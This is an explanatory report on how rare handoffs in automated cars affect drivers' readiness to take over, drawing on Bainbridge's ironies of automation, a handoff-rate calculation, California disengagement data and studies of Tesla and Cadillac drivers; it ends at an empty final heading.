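# Rare handoffs in automated driving and their effect on drivers' readiness to take over

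## What a handoff is and when a driver must take over

Driving automation steers, accelerates and brakes a car for long stretches without input from the person at the wheel. Every system that carmakers have sold to the public so far works only on some roads and in some conditions, so control sometimes has to pass back to the driver. This transfer is called a handoff, whether the driver or the system starts it. The driver's part is the takeover, which means noticing that something has changed, understanding the situation, and steering or braking.

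As automation improves, handoffs become rarer, so drivers get less practice at them, expect them less, and may handle the few that remain badly. Even if each takeover goes worse, the roads may not become more dangerous overall, because that also depends on the number of handoffs. If handoffs become rare enough, crashes could fall even though drivers have become much worse at taking over.

### From takeover request to stable driving

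Suppose a driver is watching a film on the dashboard screen in slow motorway traffic at 60 km/h, in a car that allows its driver to look away from the road. Roadworks begin some way ahead, and the lane markings run out. The automation cannot keep to a lane that its sensors cannot detect, so the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. A chime sounds, a message appears and the film stops. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the approval rule for systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without further input from the driver, requires any screen in use for something other than driving to cut out as soon as the request begins.

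The driver now has a time budget, which is the time between the request and the moment the driver must be in control. Mercedes-Benz allows ten seconds, according to Liang's Delft doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026). In ten seconds a car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 metres at 130 km/h. The automation keeps driving during this time and may slow the car. The driver looks up, takes hold of the wheel, sees the cones, works out that the traffic is merging to the left, and then steers.

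That first deliberate input marks the end of what researchers call takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, notes that experimenters usually detect this input as a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. The takeover itself lasts longer, because the driving is stable only once the driver has guided the car into the shifted lane, matched the speed of the other cars and stopped making corrections. A fast first input can even be a bad sign, since tight time budgets tend to produce both quick reactions and poor driving.

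Takeover times vary widely. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, De Winter and colleagues that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distribution has a long tail of slow times, so a time budget based on the average would be too short for many drivers. Takeovers also took longer in heavier traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Field tests of automated cars in California gave a much lower average of 1.14 seconds over 1,143 takeovers, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that simulators and real cars give different results. But the people in those test cars were assigned to watch the road, which alone could explain much of the difference.

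Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over. More time helps up to a point, but if the request comes very early, the driver may look up, see nothing wrong, and treat it as a false alarm.

### Who must notice, and who must act

The car in the example is Level 3 on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation that can drive anywhere a human can). Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the ones that matter for handoffs, and the simplest way to tell them apart is by who must notice a problem and who must act on it.

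| Level | Who must notice a problem | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, who watches the road throughout | The driver, immediately |
| 3 | The system, which then issues a takeover request | The driver, within the time budget |
| 4 | The system | The system; a human may take over but need not |

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must monitor the road and be ready to take control at any time, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. The car may sound a warning when the automation disengages, but the driver cannot count on one. In a hands-free Level 2 car, the driver may let go of the wheel but must still watch the road. Drivers do not always do so. Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation*, cite a finding that some drivers were 50% more likely to do something else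 at the wheel with Level 2 automation on than with it off.

At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road. The system must detect when it is reaching its limits and keep driving for "at least several seconds" (SAE International, 2016) after asking the driver to take over. The driver must still stay receptive to vehicle failures as well as to these requests, according to SAE's table of roles, which is reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. For example, a driver who feels a tyre burst should respond without waiting for an alert.

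A Level 4 system does not rely on a driver to take over. If nobody responds to a takeover request, the system must bring the car to safety on its own, which is why a Level 4 car can run as a taxi with nobody at the wheel.

### Planned handoffs, unplanned handoffs and silent failures

The roadworks in the example caused an unplanned handoff. The United Nations regulation classes an event as planned if anyone could know of it in advance, for instance when the driver switches the system on, and as unplanned otherwise. A motorway exit on the route is planned. Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching ambulance and a load falling off a lorry are unplanned, as is a fault in the system itself.

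Liang's thesis instead separates planned from unplanned handoffs by how much warning the system can give. Roadworks that the car detects early enough count as planned, while sudden events, such as a car braking hard in front, count as unplanned. This division is sensible for designing time budgets, but the regulation's is more useful for considering a driver's readiness. A driver who knows from the start of the trip that the automation will end at junction 14 can prepare for it, whereas one who meets roadworks cannot, however long the warning.

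Better automation reduces unplanned handoffs but not the planned ones at motorway exits. A commuter who drives 40 km of motorway each way with the automation on, 220 days a year, has 440 planned handoffs a year on leaving the motorway. If the automation meets something it cannot handle every 500 km (an invented figure), the commuter also has about 35 unplanned handoffs a year. If that distance rose to 20,000 km, there would be fewer than one unplanned handoff a year, but still 440 planned ones. A driver can therefore take over twice a day and still be out of practice at unplanned handoffs, because the daily exits give practice with the hand movements and the car's controls but not with reacting to a surprise or diagnosing a problem.

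Some cases fall in between. If a system works only up to 60 km/h, its driver knows that the automation will end when the traffic jam clears, but not when that will be.

All these handoffs come with a takeover request, but a silent failure does not. For example, the automation may follow an old lane marking towards a barrier while the display looks normal, and the driver has to notice the problem unaided. There is no time budget, because that is counted from the request. The driver has only the time until the crash, and noticing the problem uses up part of it. Silent failures are mainly a Level 2 problem, because Level 2 relies on the driver to watch the road. They can also happen at Level 3, when the driver may be watching a film, if the system fails to detect that it has reached its limits.

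Engineers and regulators often count disengagements, which are occasions when the automation switches off during a drive. In a system-initiated disengagement, the automation switches itself off, usually after a takeover request. In a driver-initiated one, the driver switches it off with a button, the brake or the steering wheel. Drivers can do this because they have noticed a failure the system did not warn about, because they feel uneasy about a lorry alongside, or because they want to drive. A log that records only that the driver braked does not distinguish between these reasons, which complicates the road data on how often drivers take over. A driver's input also does not always switch the system off. The United Nations rule defines an override as an input that takes priority while the system is still active.

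### Operating limits and the automatic stop

Each system can drive only on certain roads, at certain speeds, and in certain weather and places. Engineers call these limits its operational design domain. UN Regulation No. 157 covers only roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h.

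Narrow limits also cause handoffs, because the car keeps reaching them. A developer can therefore make handoffs rarer by improving the car's performance within its limits or by widening them. Both changes remove unplanned handoffs. Wider limits can also remove planned ones, once the car can continue down the slip road and into town.

If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, or the car has a severe failure, a Level 3 car approved under the UN rule performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop or similar action that keeps the danger as low as possible. The places where the rule allows the car to stop include the hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the lane it is already in. A car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it, so the manoeuvre reduces the danger of a missed takeover but does not remove it.

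In the most urgent events, the system in such a car acts itself instead of handing over to the driver. It carries out an emergency manoeuvre if braking at less than 5 m/s² (roughly half the acceleration of gravity) could not prevent a collision. At Level 2, automatic emergency braking may help in the same event, but the driver remains responsible.

### What drivers can use in late 2026

Level 3 systems have nearly disappeared from the European and American new-car markets. Fortune (2021) reported that Honda's Legend, in Japan, was an early exception in a market of Level 2 systems. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for Drive Pilot at the end of 2021 and brought it to Nevada and California in 2023. The American version worked only up to 40 mph (64 km/h). In Germany, the limit rose to 95 km/h at the end of 2024, according to the technology site heise in *Autonomous Driving*. In March 2024, BMW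 introduced Personal Pilot L3, a 6,000-euro option for the 7 Series that worked up to 60 km/h on motorways.

Both makers have since withdrawn their Level 3 systems. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the S-Class it presented in January 2026 and dropped it from the revised EQS. BMW ended its system with the 7 Series facelift in the spring, citing limited benefit to customers and weak demand. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes still planned a faster Level 3 system, for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). By November that plan had changed. According to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 快科技, Mercedes technology chief Jörg Burzer told journalists that the company now intends to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with series production after 2030. Cars sold earlier with Level 3 are still on the road, but their number will not grow. Stellantis has also frozen or ended its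 programme, according to the consultancy TechInsights (2026).

China is cautiously moving the other way. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars to drive themselves in congested traffic without changing lanes, according to Yicai Global's *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*. Changan's Deepal SL03 may do so at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox Alpha S at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. It is less clear how far ordinary buyers can use them, because China Services Info's *China pilots L3 vehicles on roads* describes a conditional commercial pilot with standard number plates, whereas TechInsights describes a trial rather than a commercial launch. Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027, according to Lambert's (2026) *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.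 General Motors plans its first eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford's (2026) *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

The automated driving systems that the public can readily buy are Level 2, and they now cover far more driving than the withdrawn Level 3 systems did. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2, despite the second one's name. Ford, GM and Rivian sell hands-free systems, and BMW's Motorway Assistant allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h, with lane changes that the driver confirms by a glance, according to S&P Global Mobility (2026). Mercedes has replaced Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which drives from door to door, including through city junctions, under the driver's supervision. It is on sale in China. Selected owners in California get early access in December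 2026, and the rest of the United States follows in spring 2027, as Bierenkoven reported in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. A Mercedes driver who moves from the old system to the new one can use automation at higher speeds and on many more roads, but is no longer assured of a takeover request before having to take over.

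## The argument that better automation leaves drivers less prepared

Psychologists were studying people who supervise reliable machines long before cars could steer themselves. The best-known account of the problem, Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), considers industrial plants in which a computer controls the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. The designer automates whatever can be automated, and the operator has to do the rest and watch the computer. Bainbridge argued that automation weakens the abilities this job requires.

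### Bainbridge's diagnosis

The first of these abilities is manual control. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overcorrect, so the output swings back and forth around the target. With experience, operators learn the right gain (how large a correction to make for a given error) and the right timing. Gain and timing deteriorate most when a skill goes unused, so a once-expert operator who has spent months watching a computer may perform like a beginner. In a car, too much gain means turning the wheel too far and then too far back. An operator who is out of practice also has to wait to see what each action does, and cannot easily tell a fault in the plant from the effects of a clumsy correction.

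Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves largely by acting on it and seeing the result, so Bainbridge expected them to remember little of what they were taught in a classroom without practice. A driver who learned years ago how a car behaves on standing water may fail to recall it in the two seconds when they need it.

Even an operator with perfect skills and memory would lack a current picture of the process. People who run a plant by hand keep a set of predictions and plans in mind, and Bainbridge noted that they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over so they could develop these. Mercedes gave its Level 3 drivers ten seconds to take over. A motorway is much simpler to understand than a plant, but a driver who looks up from a film still does not know which cars have been closing in from behind.

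Takeovers also tend to come when conditions are abnormal. The operator must then take unusual actions, and so ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation has made the operator less skilled, and the emergency adds to the workload. The emergency may also have developed unseen, because an automatic controller can compensate for a fault until it reaches its limits. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017) describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limits, and the aircraft went into a steep spiral dive before the crew regained control. A lane-keeping system that steers against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre could hide the problem from a driver in the same way.

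Another of Strauch's cases shows how these difficulties combine. The captain and staff captain of a cruise ship had entered unsuitable settings into its automatic navigation system and then left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship turning too sharply and reasonably switched to manual steering, but he did not know about the settings, and his corrections made the swings larger. The ship heeled 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of oscillation, although Strauch's account suggests that the mate's lack of understanding of the situation contributed more than a lack of steering practice.

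The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. An experienced operator loses a skill through lack of use, which researchers call skill decay, while a newcomer may never acquire it. Deskilling is the wider loss across a group and includes both. Most of today's drivers learned to drive without automation, so even if they take over well, that does not show that people who learn in automated cars will do the same.

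Frequent alarms at least give operators practice. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need human help, may require the greatest investment in training. Her suggested remedies included regular periods of manual control.

The paper bases its argument on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Accidents like those Strauch describes show that the problem can occur, but not how often. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) cites a count of 26 accidents at major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding and working with the automation. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times pilots took over successfully.

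### From control rooms to cars

Casner, Hutchins and Norman (2016) applied the argument to cars in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*. In an essay with the same title, Norman (2016) summarises their warning that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security and that people are bad at staying alert for long periods when nothing happens. Drivers are also worse placed than pilots, because they have little training and perhaps a fraction of a second to respond. Pilots are highly trained and can still take minutes to work out what is wrong, but they usually have those minutes because an airliner cruises at an altitude of about 10 km.

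Norman writes that a driver needs ten seconds or more to notice and understand an anomaly. A car at 60 mph travels about 270 metres in ten seconds. The average takeover time is far shorter, at 2.72 seconds, but it is measured only to the first steering or braking input, which a driver can make before understanding the situation. Norman cites no study for the ten seconds in the essay, so the figure should be treated as a rough estimate.

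Norman has long held that the move from manual to fully automatic driving is most dangerous when it is mostly complete. Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next), has turned a similar idea into a general rule, the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. More automation can mean automation that performs more functions, runs for longer, operates at a higher level or handles longer sequences of tasks.

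The reasons, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), include complacency when nothing goes wrong, too much trust in the automation, and boredom. All of these get worse as the automation gets better. Endsley concluded that the conundrum "will undermine performance and safety in many applications" as long as they depend on human oversight. But the conundrum describes only how well people perform when they have to take over, not how often they have to.

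### Four reasons for worse takeovers

Drivers could get worse at taking over for four different reasons, which call for different evidence.

Bainbridge's operator might go months without controlling the plant by hand. A driver who uses automation only on motorways still steers and brakes in town every day, so the argument that control skills fade without use is weaker for cars, at least for now. But that driver does not practise responding to a surprise at motorway speed. If carmakers extend automation to town driving, ordinary steering will go unpractised too.

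Reliable automation can lower drivers' expectation of a failure even if they have lost no skill. After 20,000 miles without trouble, a driver can reasonably assume that the next ten minutes will also be uneventful. An experimenter could tell lower expectation from lost skill by warning some drivers that a failure is coming, since the warning would restore the expectation but not the skill.

Drivers who expect nothing to happen are more likely to look away from the road. However often handoffs occur, attention can also lapse because drivers are bored or because a Level 3 car allows them to watch a film. Even watching the road may not be enough to prepare a driver to take over. Lecture slides from NASA distinguish failing to notice that something is wrong from failing to understand it, and link the second failure partly to the person no longer operating the controls.

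Automation might sometimes improve awareness, because a driver who is not steering has more time to look around. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Endsley suggests that awareness becomes more variable under automation. The drivers' own judgement is weak evidence, since a meta-analysis of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures.

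Developers may solve the common, easy problems first. The remaining handoffs could then be too hard even for an alert, practiced driver, so the share of failed takeovers would rise even though drivers were as prepared as before. Rare handoffs are not always hard, though, since mud on a sensor might cause one on an empty, straight road. Bainbridge made the stronger claim that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. In driving, this could happen if the easy handoffs had been giving drivers practice for the hard ones.

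### Failures per takeover and failures per mile

Two quantities determine how often takeovers go wrong on the road. The handoff rate, r, is the number of handoffs per mile driven with the automation on. The takeover failure probability, p, is the chance that a takeover goes wrong, given that a handoff occurs. Multiplying them gives the number of failures per mile:

takeover failures per mile = r × p

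The three cars in this table are hypothetical, and the figures count only unplanned handoffs. The last column is calculated for a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year with the automation on.

| Car | Handoff rate (r) | Takeover failure probability (p) | Failures per million miles | Handoffs per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 per 1,000 miles | 2% | 20 | 12 a year |
| B | 1 per 2,000 miles | 6% | 30 | 6 a year |
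| C | 1 per 100,000 miles | 10% | 1 | 1 in about 8 years |

Car B hands over half as often as car A, but its drivers are three times as likely to fail at each handoff, so it has 1.5 times as many failures per mile. Car C's drivers are five times as likely to fail as car A's, but car C hands over only a hundredth as often, so it has a twentieth as many failures per mile as car A. Endsley's conundrum would hold for both B and C, but only B has more takeover failures per mile than A.

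Failures per mile rise only if the chance of a failed handoff (p) grows by a larger factor than the number of handoffs per mile (r) shrinks. For example, if r falls by 10%, p has to grow by more than about 11%, such as from 2% to just over 2.2%.

The failure probability p also cannot exceed 1, so it can rise to at most fifty times car A's 2%. If handoffs are rarer than one per 50,000 miles, failures per mile must be lower than car A's, even if every takeover fails. If all of car C's takeovers failed, it would have 10 failures per million miles, half of car A's 20.

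This makes Norman's claim about the most dangerous stage more precise. Failures per mile could rise as automation improves from poor to good, then fall as handoffs almost disappear. Whether this peak exists depends on how fast p grows as r falls, which researchers have to measure.

The measurement is difficult for a car like C. If its handoffs occurred at random, more than half of its drivers would have none in five years, and almost every takeover would be the driver's first in that car or the first in years.

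Harder remaining cases need separate treatment because they can raise p without making driving more dangerous. Suppose that car A's 100 handoffs per 100,000 miles consist of 90 easy ones, of which drivers fail 1%, and 10 hard ones, of which they fail 11%. Drivers then fail 2 handoffs in all, so p is 2%. If engineers eliminate every easy handoff, p rises to 11%, but failures fall from 2 to 1.1 per 100,000 miles. Removing easy handoffs can increase total failures only if it also makes drivers worse at the hard ones. In this example, drivers would have to fail more than 20% of the hard handoffs for total failures to exceed 2.

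A study that finds drivers more likely to fail at handoffs in a car with better automation needs to compare similar handoffs. Otherwise, the higher failure rate could reflect a different mix of situations rather than a decline in drivers' readiness.

### Severity, use and comparison with manual driving

The calculation counts all takeover failures equally, whether the car drifts over a lane marking or hits a stationary lorry. Estimating harm means multiplying r × p by the average harm per failure. Car C has a twentieth of car A's failures, so it would do more harm overall only if its average failure were more than twenty times as harmful.

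There are reasons to expect some increase in severity. Endsley describes the "lumberjack effect", a term from the psychologist Christopher Wickens, in which automation improves routine performance but can lead to more catastrophic outcomes in unusual situations. Better automation may also work at higher speeds. The United Nations rule raised its limit from 60 to 130 km/h, which allows a car to have almost five times as much kinetic energy during a late takeover.

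People may also use better automation differently. They may switch it on in heavy rain, set off when tired, or no longer take over as a precaution when a situation makes them uneasy. Any of these could change r or p. Drivers may also use it for more miles. If takeover failures per mile fell to a twentieth but automated miles grew thirtyfold, total takeover failures would rise by half.

Whether the roads became more dangerous would still depend on what those miles replaced. If people would otherwise have driven them by hand, the crashes should be compared with those they would have had as drivers. According to Norman, there was about one death per 100 million miles driven in the US in 2014. Over that distance, car A would have 2,000 takeover failures, car B 3,000 and car C 100. Deaths from failed takeovers alone would stay below the 2014 rate only if fewer than one failure in 2,000 were fatal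 in car A, fewer than one in 3,000 in car B and fewer than one in 100 in car C.

Even this is a rough test. The automation may also cause crashes that involve no handoff, and these count against it. The American figure covers all roads, but drivers use automation mostly on motorways, which are safer per mile than other roads even when a human is driving. Car B might still be safer than manual driving, despite having more takeover failures than car A, if its automation prevented enough ordinary crashes.

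### Choosing between the driver and an automatic response

A designer who expects drivers to take over badly can have the car respond to some failures itself. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) decide whether a human or a machine should detect failures by comparing the expected value of each choice. Their method requires the probability that each will miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, how good or bad the results of right and wrong decisions are, and the prior probability of failure (how likely a failure is before anyone looks for it).

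In a simplified version that counts only the costs of mistakes, let q be the prior probability, m the probability of missing a real failure, and f the probability of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. The expected cost on each occasion is then:

q × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − q) × f × (cost of a false alarm)

The designer works this out for both the driver and the machine, and chooses whichever has the lower figure. Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 needless stops. The machine misses 2% of failures and stops needlessly on 0.5% of the occasions when nothing is wrong. The driver stops needlessly on only 0.1% of them but misses more failures. This table gives the harm per million occasions, in needless stops, rounded. All the figures are invented.

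| Failures per million occasions | Share that the driver misses | Cost with the driver | Cost with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 101,000 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 2,000 | 5,200 |
| 10 | 50% | 6,000 | 5,200 |

The machine is the better choice when failures are common, because it misses fewer of them than the driver does. When failures are rare, the designer should rely on the driver, because the machine's false alarms do more harm than its better detection prevents. But that holds only if the driver still misses just 10% of failures. If rarity itself raises the driver's miss rate to 50%, the machine is again the better choice.

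Sheridan and Parasuraman treat the prior probability of failure as independent of the choice between human and machine. If Bainbridge and Endsley are right, however, the driver's chance of missing a failure depends on that probability. A designer who measures that chance in a simulator where something fails every few minutes may get the 10% in the second row, even though the figure on the road is closer to the 50% in the third.

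## Road data on how often drivers take over

The argument that better automation leaves drivers less prepared depends on handoffs having become rarer. They have become rarer in the cars that companies test in California, although unevenly, and one company's figures recently got much worse. The evidence on cars that people can buy is more limited. Researchers have recorded drivers for a few weeks or months at a time, often in cars that needed a takeover every few miles.

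### California's disengagement reports

In 2014 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began requiring annual disengagement reports from companies that test automated cars on public roads. The reports cover cars at Level 3 and above. In most of the driving relevant to this report, a safety driver employed to watch the road sat at the wheel and took over when necessary.

The table gives the average distance between disengagements. Waymo's first two figures come from Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) and the 2019 figures from Claims Journal (2020). The rest come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, a press release in which a campaign group uses DMV data to argue against limits on Uber's liability. Each reporting year ends in November.

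| Developer | Year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2017 | 5,600 |
| Waymo | 2018 | 11,000 |
| Waymo | 2019 | 13,219 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 19,234 |
| Cruise | 2019 | 12,221 |
| Zoox | 2025 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 646 |

Waymo's average distance between disengagements more than tripled in eight years. It doubled in the first year but rose by only 45% between 2019 and 2025. These averages come from large samples, since Waymo's cars drove 1.26 million miles in 2018, according to Automotive Fleet, and 3.35 million in 2025. Zoox's average depends on only 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles. If they occurred at random, the true average could plausibly be from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Nuro's average fell, as its disengagements rose from 103 in 2024 to 244 in 2025 while its cars drove fewer miles.

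These cars are not sold to the public, but a private owner who drove 12,000 automated miles a year would have a disengagement about every 19 months at Waymo's rate and about every five years at Zoox's.

### Why the averages mislead

Companies have counted disengagements differently. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as the automation switching off because a failure was detected or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Taking over at the end of a shift did not count. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's new rules, describes the old definition as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed the regulation's wording could therefore report far fewer disengagements than one that followed the DMV's reading,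 even if their cars were identical.

Safety drivers also take over early, before anyone can tell whether the car would have handled the situation. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a survey of research in which automatic disengagements became rarer as companies gained experience, while the rate of manual ones stayed high. The reviewers attributed the high manual rate to a continuing lack of trust in the technology, but it could equally reflect company instructions to take no chances. Written descriptions of each event might have shown which explanation was right, but another analysis cited in the paper found them repetitive and often not detailed enough to reconstruct what had happened.

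The averages also depend on where the cars drive. Suppose a car needs its driver once every 1,000 miles on motorways and once every 100 miles in cities. A company that tests it for 9,000 motorway miles and 1,000 city miles will record 19 disengagements, or one every 526 miles. The next year the car needs its driver half as often on both kinds of road, but the company splits its 10,000 miles equally between motorways and cities. It now records 27 or 28 disengagements, or about one every 364 miles, so its average falls even though the car has improved. A similar change in where its cars drove could explain Nuro's decline, but so could worse software or more cautious safety drivers. A company can also raise its average by repeating routes that its cars already handle well.

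The disengagement record leaves out the most mature driving. Companies did not have to report disengagements under deployment permits, which allow them to offer a service to the public, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Companies may be using the cars still in testing to try new software or unfamiliar streets, which could explain why Waymo's average rose so slowly after 2019. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel also has no driver to take over, even if remote staff sometimes help it. The DMV warned that the reports were not meant for comparing companies.

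### What California counts from 2026

The 2025 disengagement reports were the last, because on 28 April 2026 California adopted new rules that replace disengagements with several other measures (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The measure closest to a disengagement is a system failure that affects the driving. The DMV defined this in its draft text as a malfunction, in the automation or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. In testing, such a failure counts only if the test driver takes over in response.

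Companies must also report crashes, miles travelled and driverless cars that get stuck. During testing, they must report hard braking, which the DMV's February proposal defined as slowing by at least 3 m/s at more than 5 m/s² on roads with limits of 35 mph or higher. The requirements depend on the permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Trucking Dive reported that the December 2025 draft called for monthly reports during testing and quarterly reports during deployment.

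The DMV dropped disengagements because it concluded that they gave no meaningful insight into safety. The new measure excludes takeovers that drivers made for convenience or out of caution, but it may also exclude some that matter. For example, if a car misjudges a junction and the driver has to grab the wheel, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned because every component worked as designed. Researchers also cannot use the new counts to extend the old series, since a lower count in 2026 would partly reflect the narrower definition.

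California's newest figures, for 2025, are companies' counts from their own test cars. They do not give a takeover rate for the Level 2 systems that the public now uses.

### Takeovers by Tesla drivers

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, is the largest study of ordinary drivers considered here. The team filmed Tesla drivers, who covered 323,384 miles according to Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary on the news site Slashdot. Autopilot was on for 34.8% of that distance, or about 112,500 miles. The team examined 18,928 disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash. That is at least one disengagement for every 6 miles on Autopilot and one tricky situation for every 13. The true rates are higher if the team examined only some of the disengagements.

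Annotators watched each difficult situation and found no late or missed responses. In Rei's breakdown of a slightly lower total of 8,682 situations, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% and reacted promptly in 4.5%, with the remaining 4.9% classed as "other". Fridman's team concluded that the drivers had kept "functional vigilance", meaning they could still detect critical signals and judge when to drive themselves.

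However, the team started from disengagements, so the method could not have found the most worrying lapses. If a driver missed a hazard and avoided a crash by luck, perhaps because the other car braked, there was no Autopilot disengagement to annotate. The data also contained no crashes. The study is good evidence that drivers who took over usually did so in time, but not that drivers took over whenever they should have.

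The drivers in the sample may also have been unusually careful. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*, Edward Niedermeyer pointed out that the team recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, where many members are enthusiasts. Other participants borrowed MIT's cars after passing checks on their criminal and driving records, and had more training than a typical buyer. These objections hold even though Niedermeyer is a long-standing critic of Tesla's safety claims and disclosed a previous dispute with Fridman.

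Fridman's team suggested that Autopilot's flaws might have kept drivers alert, since people learn a system's limits by seeing it fail. If so, the result may not apply to a better system. At one disengagement every 6 miles, a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year on Autopilot takes over about 2,000 times, compared with 12 times in the hypothetical car A. The study therefore provides little evidence about drivers who get almost no practice taking over.

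MIT researchers later used a dataset of about 500,000 miles of driving to model where drivers looked around the time of 290 disengagements that the drivers initiated. According to InsideEVs, the researchers did not think there was enough evidence to call such systems unsafe.

### Why drivers take over

Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) note in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* that drivers start far more handoffs than the car does at Levels 1 and 2. They summarise one analysis of MIT's recordings that sorted 739 takeovers by eight Cadillac drivers and eight Tesla drivers into normal, braking, accelerating and evasive ones. Another examined 428 complete disengagements by 14 Cadillac drivers or their cars, and classed the drivers' reasons as strategic (to do with the trip), manoeuvre-related or a matter of moment-to-moment control. In both cases the researchers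 had to infer the reasons from what the car and driver did.

Schwager and colleagues studied 17 Porsche employees who commuted for a week with a Level 1 system that controls speed, including on bends and at roundabouts, but leaves the steering to the driver. The drivers recorded a spoken explanation after each intervention. They intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 km, or once every 1.3 km, including changes to the set speed. The roads were mostly rural, and the system could not deal with red lights or give way to other traffic, so a motorway system would need far fewer interventions.

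Drivers most often took over because of personal preference, such as wanting to take a bend faster. They also took over when the car reached a situation outside its limits, or when its map or sensors were wrong. This complicates any count of takeovers, because if engineers program a car to take bends the way its owner likes, takeovers become rarer even though the system fails just as often. All 17 drivers agreed that they would be more satisfied with fewer takeovers, so carmakers have a commercial reason to eliminate even the harmless ones that give drivers practice.

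### Handoffs that the car starts

*Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer) covers only handoffs started by the automation. Fourteen drivers from the Boston area each borrowed a Cadillac CT6 for a month in 2018 or 2019. The car's Super Cruise system allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways and uses a camera to check that the driver is facing the road. The system started 265 handoffs over 5,514 miles of use, or about one every 21 miles.

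Some of the 265 handoffs happened because the system failed, and others because the car reached its operating limits, for example at roadworks. Drivers caused some themselves, for example by accelerating too hard. The handoffs were therefore not all surprises. The number per driver ranged from 0 to 52. Comparing drivers who had many handoffs with those who had few would help show whether practice matters, but 14 drivers are too few for that, especially as they drove different distances.

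The researchers analysed 187 of the handoffs in detail. Between the five seconds before a handoff and the five seconds after it, the share of glances at the road fell from 83% to 68%, while the share at the instruments rose from 8% to 27%. Drivers were probably trying to find out what the car had just done, which took their eyes off the road just as they became responsible for steering. Those with a hand already on the wheel resumed steering in 1.8 seconds on average, and those driving hands-free in 2.4 seconds. In 89% of cases cruise control kept managing the speed, so the drivers had less to do than in a full takeover.

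### Attention over weeks of use

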